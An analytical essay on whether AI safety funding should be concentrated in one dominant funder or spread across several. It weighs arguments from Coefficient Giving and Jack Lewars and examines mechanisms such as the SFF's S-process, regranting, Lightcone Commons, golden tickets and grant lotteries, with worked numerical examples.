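One argument for concentration is that good judgment is scarce. Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says most of the new philanthropic money can't be granted until a tiny number of people find and vet projects. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have private information about how the grantees performed.

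A commenter who has sometimes been a temporary evaluator for the SFF found this puzzling, because those evaluators study the field for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. If that works, the commenter argued, grantmaking can't be so hard, and if it doesn't, the SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that the SFF mostly responds to applications, while the new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes far more time and knowledge. Good organizations can also lack money because Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to review them again, or because they want other donors.

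Duijf's simulations support relying on experts when evidence is weak, but only if somebody can identify the experts. This is difficult when people still disagree about which work has succeeded.

Scarcity also doesn't explain why the experts should share an employer. In the earlier calculation with a fixed budget, one funder that averaged five judges' scores did better than five separate funders, though only slightly when the judges shared much of their error. So concentration helps if the funder collects several independent scores for each proposal. Coefficient Giving has moved toward faster decisions by fewer people, and approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if powerful AI is near, but a funder that decides this way loses most of the advantage of averaging.

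Critical mass is another argument for large funders, which can act as Kitcher's laboratory director. If Resolution had needed its $160 million from one source in one year, only three funders in the table could have provided it, and the grant would have taken four-fifths of Longview's expected total. Critical mass matters for work that needs a large team or a lot of computing from the start, but several funders can jointly support such work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal backers of one research organization, including Coefficient Giving, the SFF and Schmidt Sciences. Joint funding becomes fragile only when the project can't start unless every funder agrees.

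A central funder can also avoid duplication, because it knows what it has already paid for, and it has nobody to free-ride on. But donors who want the problem solved, no matter who solves it, have little reason to free-ride, and in the bandit models a dominant funder gained little by absorbing a small one.

Sharing information would prevent much of the remaining duplication. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the SFF why it had not fully funded each applicant, so that the SFF would know whether it had rejected the applicant or just had a long queue. This is sensible and would take little effort, provided that funders share facts and reasons along with their verdicts. If they see only each other's grants, they may start an information cascade. FAR.AI calls its list of supporters "a strong vote of confidence", but support from five funders that relied on one another's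 judgment would be weaker evidence than five independent decisions.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to concentrate funding if some projects are dangerous, funders' errors are fairly independent, and funders don't compensate by becoming more cautious.

A sole funder is safer only when its judgment is sound. The field's most disputed grant, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, came from Open Philanthropy, which was already the dominant funder. One reader of Muehlhauser's post called the grant fairly terrible in hindsight and wanted a public account of what went wrong. Whether or not the grant was a mistake, having one main funder did not prevent it. A dominant funder can also make a larger mistake than a small one.

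### The case for several large funders

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory service for major donors, said in 2026 that he would rather have a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving than a Coefficient Giving twice as big. The choice is a practical one because philanthropists may soon have more than $37 billion in new wealth from AI companies to give away.

Lewars's first concern is that many grantees depend on Coefficient Giving and have no other funder that could take over if it stopped paying. He has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans. A second funder would reduce this tailoring of plans only if it wanted something different, because otherwise applicants would write the same proposal for both.

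Lewars also argues that several capable people will catch more of each other's blind spots if they work in separate organizations. The mock NIH panels give this some support, because their members converged within each panel but not across panels. However, a single funder could get part of the same benefit by recording its staff's scores before they talk.

A dominant funder is also a single point of failure. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, had given about $32 million to AI safety in half a year when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Some grantees had to return money. None of the models includes the collapse of a funder, but the effect can be worked out. If every funder has the same chance of failing, dividing the money among several doesn't change the expected loss, but it makes a total loss much less likely, as long as the funders don't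 fail together. When funding has diminishing returns, losing half the money reduces a field's progress by less than half.

Size also matters because a process built for $100 million grants suits $100,000 grants badly. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth only $9.15 million in total, and it decides on its smallest ones in about five days. Small funders can also find projects that larger ones later support. Manifund's regrantors, who have their own budgets to give away, gave $38,000 to the newsletter ChinaTalk when it was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year. *Regranting in 2026* reports that ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and has received money from Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. One hand-picked success is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates how a small first grant can give a larger funder something to judge.

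Lewars concedes that new foundations would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers and might hire people with the same views. He accepts that they would probably make worse grants at first, lose economies of scale, and sometimes pay for the same thing twice, and that they could fund something harmful that everyone else had turned down. He replies that fewer than 15 large funders are likely to emerge, that such a group can share information, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he advises donors and runs a small fund.

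The concession about hiring matters most. Take the 2026 figures for the five largest funders and add another $1 billion:

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving doubles | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A second funder of the same size | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The table gives the effective number of independent judgments. A second large funder nearly doubles it if the new staff judge independently, but adds very little if they share half of their errors with everyone else. Lewars's conclusion therefore holds if the new funder recruits outside the usual circle, but is much weaker if it hires Coefficient Giving's former staff. He thinks there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism. But outsiders need time to learn the field, so a funder that wants independent judgment may have to accept weaker judgment at first.

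Coefficient Giving expects to nearly triple its AI safety commitments in 2026, which weakens another of Lewars's arguments. He doubts that any large organization can more than double its giving in a year, which would leave new money idle. His argument may hold for much larger sums, because Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as its main limit.

### What the dominant funder says about itself

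In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and says that it was catching up. It was glad that AISTOF had already been funding such work independently. The bandit models predict that an independent funder with a different estimate of an option's value will keep testing it while the largest funder holds back, and this is the best example of that in the field.

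Its other reasons for wanting more funders do not depend on the models, and would hold even if every donor agreed about what works. Good Ventures declines some grants that the staff consider outstanding, including some to conservative policy groups. Advocates also need funders who suit their political setting, so a group working on European policy benefits from European money. Many grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give them another dollar.

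For these reasons, Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The claim is plausible, given the restrictions on Good Ventures, but Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors to advise when it made the claim, and it relied on its own estimates. Donors who follow its recommendations would fill the gaps it already knows about but do little about those it hasn't noticed.

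Agent foundations may be one of those gaps. In late 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* reported that most work of this kind did not meet Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the approach began, turned from technical research to communications and policy. The funder may have been right, since experiments on real models had become possible and were producing results. But *What just happened?* argues that a theory of agents could still help align systems built by today's methods. If only one or two funders are large enough to sustain a research group, an approach can nearly disappear because of a judgment that reasonable people dispute. Kitcher's argument about continental drift applies even if the judgment was correct, because a few people working on an unlikely theory take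 very little away from the field's other work.

### Creativity and the time available

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie reaches a related conclusion from the nature of the subject. He distinguishes cold searches, which work methodically through nearby solutions, from hot ones, which leap to distant solutions. In this sense, a community is creative if it is likely to explore a wide range of solutions, even if its members aren't creative themselves. Cautious people who start far apart can together cover as much ground as a few bold ones.

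Currie argues that studying threats to human survival calls for hot searches. These events have no precedent, so there is little data to build a model from. They involve complex systems that nobody can isolate and test in parts. Researchers also don't know which dangers they have overlooked or which disciplines will turn out to matter. Yet scientists face incentives to stay close to established work. Currie lists centralized funding as one cause, because it tends to favor large, safe projects.

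The argument is informal, and Currie calls the list of causes speculative. It also draws mainly on public science agencies. Coefficient Giving can approve $10 million in 12 days, or recruit a founder for an organization that doesn't yet exist, so it has more freedom to be bold than a government panel. The part of the argument about a tendency toward large projects fits Coefficient Giving better. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million each in 2026 alone, and it says it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

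Landscape models support Currie's case for creativity when the space of possible projects is large and nobody knows where the valuable ones are. A wide search is then not much riskier than a narrow one. This no longer holds when some projects are dangerous, so the case for creativity is stronger for theory and for testing safeguards than for research that makes AI systems more capable.

Exploration also takes time, and many funders think little is left. In the earlier choice between an established method that yields 3 units a year and a new one with a 20 percent chance of yielding 10, a one-year trial of the new method is worthwhile if at least two years remain, assuming no discounting. A two-year trial is worthwhile only if at least four remain. A funder who believes transformative AI will arrive within three years would therefore have reason to run the one-year trial but not the two-year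 one.

Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for AI arriving within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates. So a single funder can plan for several timelines at once. But if its leaders become convinced of one date, they can move the whole budget, and a slow line of research would then need another funder who disagrees with them.

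## Arrangements between one funder and many

A foundation can protect unpopular lines of work from its leaders' changes of mind by letting people who disagree each spend part of its money. Conversely, separate donors can keep their own accounts but rely on the same evaluators. AI safety donors have tried both arrangements. Research funders elsewhere limit a panel's control by leaving some decisions to one reviewer or to chance.

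### Regranting

In regranting, a donor divides money among several people, who each give their share away without asking the others. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) proposes raising $2 million, enough for 40 regrantors with $50,000 each.

Suppose all 40 regrantors hear about an unusual project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of liking it enough to spend the whole $50,000. The chance that at least one funds it is 98.5 percent. If the project needs $500,000 to start, at least ten must back it, and the chance of that is only about 0.5 percent. Small pots are therefore much better suited to funding a researcher's salary than a laboratory. But if each regrantor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a harmful project, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one funds it.

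Regranting is fast. The Falcon Fund, led by a Manifund regrantor, aims to decide within a week. Regranting sacrifices some expertise, since most regrantors have other jobs, but *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants can compete with the work of full-time grantmakers. That is plausible if people begin with the few projects they know best, but the evidence is thin. One of the "top hits" that Manifund lists had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Manifund estimates a roughly tenfold return based on the money the organization raised later, but later investors may just have had the same tastes.

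Under regranting, no single grantmaker's blind spot can stop a project, but somebody still chooses the regrantors. Manifund's list of candidates begins with people who have regranted before and whose grants "looked good".

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The SFF coordinates its evaluators, called recommenders, more closely. In its S-process ("simulation process"), each recommender draws a curve for every applicant they assess, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these determine how much money each recommender directs. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving a little money to whichever applicant they currently value most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves until the last meeting, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

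Suppose that two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $150,000. The table shows how much good they think each successive $50,000 would do.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, then 8, then 2 | 6, then 3, then 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 8, then 7, then 1 | 0 | 9, then 5, then 2 |

If Ana and Ben take turns giving $1,000, Ana starts with A and Ben with C. Once A and C have $50,000 each, both would rather give to A, so they split its next $50,000. After that, A would benefit little from more money, so Ana gives her last $75,000 to B and Ben gives his to C. A ends up with $100,000, B with $75,000 and C with $125,000. A panel that required both to agree would have funded only A.

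Now suppose Ana thinks C is harmful and would rate every $50,000 it receives at −10. The S-process still makes the same grants, because Ana wasn't giving C anything. A panel that averaged the two ratings would give C nothing. To stop the grant, Ana would have to persuade Ben or the donor. SFF recommenders can publicly disown a grant, which puts an asterisk beside it in the published list but doesn't block it. In 2025, a recommended grant of $667,000 to a company called Ovelle Bio had two asterisks.

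The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how far opinions differed among twelve recommenders working in three groups. Of the 88 grants, 33 drew money from only one group and nine from all three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was to get $1.6 million, nearly all of it from one group of three people. A group that gave a project nothing may still have liked it, since recommenders stop allocating money once others have met an applicant's needs.

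The SFF also included a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. It directed about a tenth of the money, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organization FAR.AI, but gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nothing. A donor can therefore fund both projects that individual recommenders are enthusiastic about and projects with consensus support, and choose how much money goes to each.

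### Where the S-process breaks

Drawing the curves is difficult. In 2021 the software drew a straight line by default, from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the last useful one. If an applicant could use $200,000, the 100,000th dollar was worth half as much as the first. If the applicant persuaded a recommender that it could use $400,000, that same dollar was worth three-quarters as much as the first. Applicants therefore had a reason to ask for too much. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after the author objected.

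The SFF asked recommenders for 30 hours of work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* spending more, sometimes several times as much, and says that over 200 applications were too many to keep track of. *SFF is very suboptimal*, whose author probably read no application in full, says that recommenders often relied on AI-generated summaries. If a summary leaves something out, everyone who relies on it can make the same mistake, even if their opinions differ.

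Applicants wait five months for a decision. SFF staff replied that the fund also has a faster route, through which it approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. About 40 people, called speculators, can each approve grants alone from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000. This is regranting with much larger budgets than Manifund proposes.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026) points out that a permanent foundation's staff, unlike a temporary panel, can follow a grantee for years, attach conditions to a grant, and keep sensitive reasoning private. SFF staff answered that three to six recommenders usually return each year, and that the paid staff and speculators carry knowledge over. That continuity helps, but a recommender hired for three months still can't promise a grantee support for the following year.

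The donors make the final decisions, which makes the process less independent but also limits the harm it can do. In 2026 the SFF's organizers declined to arrange some grants that recommenders wanted, and asked a panel of outside organizations for nonbinding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The organizers admitted that the process had caused confusion and delay. Stating the grounds for refusal before the round opens would provide the same check with less confusion and delay for applicants.

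The S-process doesn't require consensus, so it avoids the error of rejecting proposals that a majority fails to understand. It doesn't remove errors that come from the donor's taste, the choice of recommenders or the information they share. Discussion may also make the recommenders' opinions converge, as it did in the mock NIH panels. The SFF keeps each recommender's initial and final curves, so it could measure how much they converge.

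### Several donors, the same evaluators

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, extends the S-process to many donors. Each donor ranks projects, evaluators or both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving that round. If Ana and Ben were donors, each would pay half of A's $100,000 and have $100,000 left for their own favorite, so each of the three applicants would receive $100,000.

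Splitting the bill weakens one motive for free-riding but doesn't eliminate it. Lightcone Commons explains that donors would rather give last, because once others have paid for the projects everybody likes, they can spend their own money on what only they care about. Ben could still leave A off his list, in which case Ana would pay the whole $100,000 and Ben would have $50,000 more for C. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

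The platform brings in more donors, but not necessarily more judgments about what to fund. Habryka advises donors to spend about ten hours choosing evaluators to follow, or 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves. Most busy donors will presumably follow evaluators, and many may follow the same ones. Two of the nine SFF recommenders named publicly in 2025, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, are also among Lightcone's 15 evaluators. Habryka selects the evaluators, except for those whom donors bring, so a donor who wants an independent opinion would do well to bring their own evaluator.

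Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises the concern that they will recommend whatever pleases donors. Habryka replies that evaluators with different worldviews criticize one another, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to avoid disagreeing in front of the donor. Both effects are probably real. Criticism will expose weak arguments, but not assumptions that the donor and all the evaluators share.

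Donors can also appoint "direct grantors", who can each make grants immediately and alone. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes to refill the grantor's budget. Grantors therefore recover their money when the evaluators later agree with them, but a grantor who backs projects that the evaluators dislike will run out of money unless a donor adds more. This rewards grantors for predicting the evaluators' taste, so a donor who wants independent judgment would do better to refill some budgets regardless of what the evaluators decide.

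No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant, so the unilateralist's curse still applies to dangerous research. However, evaluators can usually read one another's objections before the donors commit, and a donor can require a review before any direct grant goes out.

### Golden tickets

A funder can keep an ordinary panel but let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule it. In the Villum Experiment, a program of the Danish foundation Villum Fonden, reviewers read anonymous applications, and each has one "golden ticket" that secures a grant whatever the others think. If five reviewers score an unusual proposal 10, 4, 4, 4 and 3, its average is 5, and it ranks below a proposal that they all score 6. The reviewer who gave the unusual proposal a 10 can still fund it with a golden ticket.

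Investors use similar rules. Andrey Malenko, Ramana Nanda, Matthew Rhodes-Kropf and Savitha Sundaresan found in *Catching Outliers* that many major venture capital funds will make an early-stage investment if one partner champions it, but require a majority for later and larger ones. The investors said they do this because consensus misses the rare great success. This is evidence of what experienced investors believe, but it doesn't show that they are right. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, program directors can depart from reviewers' rankings. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of them.

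Tickets that let a single reviewer choose a proposal make selection less accurate. Suppose five reviewers score 30 proposals, and each reviewer's errors are independent and vary as much as the proposals' true values do. On average, one reviewer's favorite will be 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical proposal, while the panel's joint favorite will be 1.9 better. The loss is worth accepting only if the reviewer knows something the others don't or values something different, so funders have reason to issue few tickets.

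A golden ticket takes no extra time and protects a proposal from errors that the other reviewers share. It does not help a proposal that no reviewer understands, and the same funder still picks the reviewers. Because a ticket lets one reviewer override the panel, a funder should not let reviewers use tickets on research that could cause serious harm.

### Lotteries after a screen

Avin's simulated lottery drew from all the candidates, but real funders draw only among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which provide NZ$150,000 for unconventional ideas. Reviewers check that a proposal is viable and could transform its field, and the council draws at random from those that pass. Starting in 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried having a jury choose some winners and drawing others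 by lot from the remaining proposals of adequate quality.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly. It estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is and draws lots only among those too close to the funding line to separate. A similar rule applied to the 2009 Australian proposals would have decided most of them without a lottery and given each of the 788 borderline proposals a 46 percent chance of a grant.

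Most of the evaluations ask whether scientists accept lotteries. In a 2020 study, Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants, and 126 of 325 replied. Sixty-three percent found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25 percent did not, but only 40 percent favored one for other kinds of grants. Winners were more supportive. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Axel Philipps interviewed scientists in Germany, who were open to combining lots with peer review but opposed a pure lottery. These studies don't show whether lotteries select better research. The Volkswagen Foundation's mixture of jury and lottery selection is well suited to testing that because both drew from the same applicants, though the numbers are small.

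A lottery prevents reviewers' shared preferences from determining which finalists get funded, but those preferences still affect who becomes a finalist. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants propose something unconventional, and the initial screen passes half of the conventional proposals but only a quarter of the unconventional ones. The unconventional share then falls from 20 percent to 11 percent before the draw. Lotteries also ignore whatever reviewers know about the finalists' merits, though this may not be much, since reviewers agree least about the strongest proposals. Lotteries are relatively safe because the screen can exclude a dangerous project before the draw.

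### Separate budgets inside one foundation

A foundation can give teams with different views separate budgets. The tracks of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) resemble this. For 2026, SFF planned $10–20 million for a main track with six recommenders and $2–4 million for each of two smaller tracks, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness (SFF, 2026). The Freedom Track ultimately directed $31.2 million and the Main Track $13.5 million.

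The smaller tracks were not confined to their themes either. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $14 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. The tracks were therefore more like panels competing for the same money than like protected budgets. That lets a donor back whichever recommenders seem most convincing, but gives little protection to a team whose views the donor finds strange.

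In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's main donor, funded two separate panels. Lightspeed Grants recommended $9.6 million and the SFF $9.2 million, from similar pools of applicants. Lightspeed decided first, and the SFF took its grants into account to avoid paying twice. Lightspeed recommended $29,400 for the research group Timaeus, and the SFF then recommended $426,000. The panels may have considered different requests, but an applicant who did poorly with one had a second chance with the other, even though both had the same donor.

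Such budgets can protect an unpopular approach only if the foundation fixes them for several years and lets each team hire its own staff. If the leadership does the hiring, the teams will share whatever errors it makes in choosing people. But with fixed budgets, a team that runs out of good projects will either fund bad ones or leave money idle while another team turns good ones away. Each team also needs enough expertise of its own, which is hard to supply when experienced grantmakers are scarce. Decisions need to be slower only on dangerous projects, which the teams should have to approve jointly.
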